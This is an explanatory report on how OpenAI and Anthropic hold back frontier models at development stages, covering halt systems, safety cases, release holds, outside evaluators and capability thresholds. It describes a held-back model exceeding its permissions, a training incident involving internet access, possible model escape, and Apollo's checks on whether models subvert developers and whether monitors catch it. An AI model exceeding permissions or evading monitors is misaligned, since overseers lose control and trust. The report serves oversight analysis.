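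Moving a model from research to internal use adds few users but can considerably widen its access. Employees can let a model use the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems, according to the Chinese technology site IThome (2026). A research stage without internet access can't directly show how a model behaves online. OpenAI can simulate that access, but Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in simulated tools.

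OpenAI can also stop a model quickly if a stage goes badly, provided someone notices the problem. IThome reports that the company's Control Room system can halt a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. OpenAI introduced the system after a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September. That incident led the company to suspend the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

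The reviews depend heavily on judgement. OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Its formal rules, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, use similar language. If a model reaches the framework's High level of dangerous capability, OpenAI won't deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also do this during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the decision.

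OpenAI applied the stricter rule in August, when it found that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company paused many Astra-related and cyber-related projects until they could meet a tougher security standard, and said it was rewriting the framework. Setting a security requirement partway through development makes sense for a model that might escape or attack other systems before it has any outside users.

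OpenAI is also trying to make the evidence more systematic through *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company said structured safety documents should be required before it continues any major run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. By 18 November it was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, which is progress but doesn't mean it has reached the standard of aviation.

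### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In November OpenAI still cited the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch. In this case, outsiders could see it keep that promise by giving up a release it had planned for October. Capability levels alone might not have revealed the problem, since a model can score no higher than its predecessor on a cyber test and still be more likely to do things nobody authorised.

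The gate's accuracy is harder to judge because OpenAI didn't release the model, so nobody can compare its behaviour inside the company with what it would have done in public. A gate that blocked models at random would also produce cases like this. OpenAI could learn more by repairing the model, forecasting how often it will exceed its permissions, and checking that forecast with a small group of outside users.

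The researchers' concerns also raise the possibility that some models will never be fit for release. Vetting users and filtering requests mainly protect against deliberate misuse, and they help less when the model itself goes beyond what an honest user asked for. If retraining can't correct that, the company may have to abandon the model or allow its use only where it can't reach anything important.

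### Anthropic's statement of 30 November

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI and described several steps that Anthropic had already taken. These measures hold back different things, though some news reports conflated them.

| Step | What Anthropic holds back | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | The start of *pretraining*, the first and longest part of training, for its next model | After at least six weeks, in January or later |
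| Release hold | General release of new frontier models | When its filters against misuse are good enough |
| Internal limit | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | After more testing and stronger monitoring |
| Waiting period | Use of a newly trained model in research on more capable successors | After 14 days |

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for example, applies the six weeks to the public release, but they apply to pretraining, as the Associated Press reports. The passage Johnson quotes from Amodei gives no date for the release hold. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the training delay, and that he will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January.

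The release hold comes closest to a gate as defined at the start, because it lasts until Anthropic has evidence that its filters work. Amodei wrote that the filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic seems to have found this weakness before the public did, which is better than what happened with Fable 5. The internal limit also shows that Anthropic now treats use by its own staff as a stage from which a model can be held back.

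The hold didn't stop every release. Fable 5.2 came out three weeks before the essay, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept updating its top models in recent months. The simplest explanation is that the hold covers newer models. Outsiders can't measure how much it has cost the company without knowing which models it covers.

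By contrast, the 14-day wait ends on a fixed date whatever anyone finds, so it isn't a gate. It is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next one. Amodei compares it with a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Safety and security research is exempt, so those teams could use the two weeks to study the model. To make the wait a gate, Anthropic would have to say what those teams must find, or fail to find, before other researchers can use the model.

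Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. As a rough comparison, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. A 60-day wait would be longer than that whole interval, whereas the 14-day wait in Anthropic's experiment is less than a third of it. Intervals between training runs may differ from those between releases, but the proposed law would clearly be a much bigger constraint than the experiment.

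Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify any of this, because they never saw the original training date and can't check the 14 days. It also points out that the delay wasn't new, since Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. The newsletter accepts that this disclosure partly answers its first objection, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic probably did move the date, but the delay may set it back less than six weeks. According to Профиль's Russian news report *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale work continues and will recover part of the lost time.

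### Who checks the gates?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its largest reinforcement-learning run and its tests of model behaviour, among other things, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California's attorney general had just sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

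Apollo's part of the work bears most directly on whether early stages are informative. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The middle two claims depend on the last. If monitors caught only one attempt in ten, a record with no detected attempts would be weak evidence of how models had behaved. Apollo therefore needs to measure the detection rate directly, for example by planting known cases and counting how many the monitors find.

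The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sets out these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are well chosen but have less access than Sam Altman promised in September. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues more broadly that the major companies already test their models before release, and that more tests or audits will achieve little unless a bad result has consequences. Bad results sometimes do have consequences, as with the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI made that decision itself and could have decided otherwise.

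Common rules would leave less to each company's discretion. On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed limit on capability. The Greek technology magazine InfoCom (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

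perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each next piece of text).

A model that gave every correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. A company can calculate perplexity precisely and at little expense before anyone uses the model, but it measures what the model can do only indirectly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next gate. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but they come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check.
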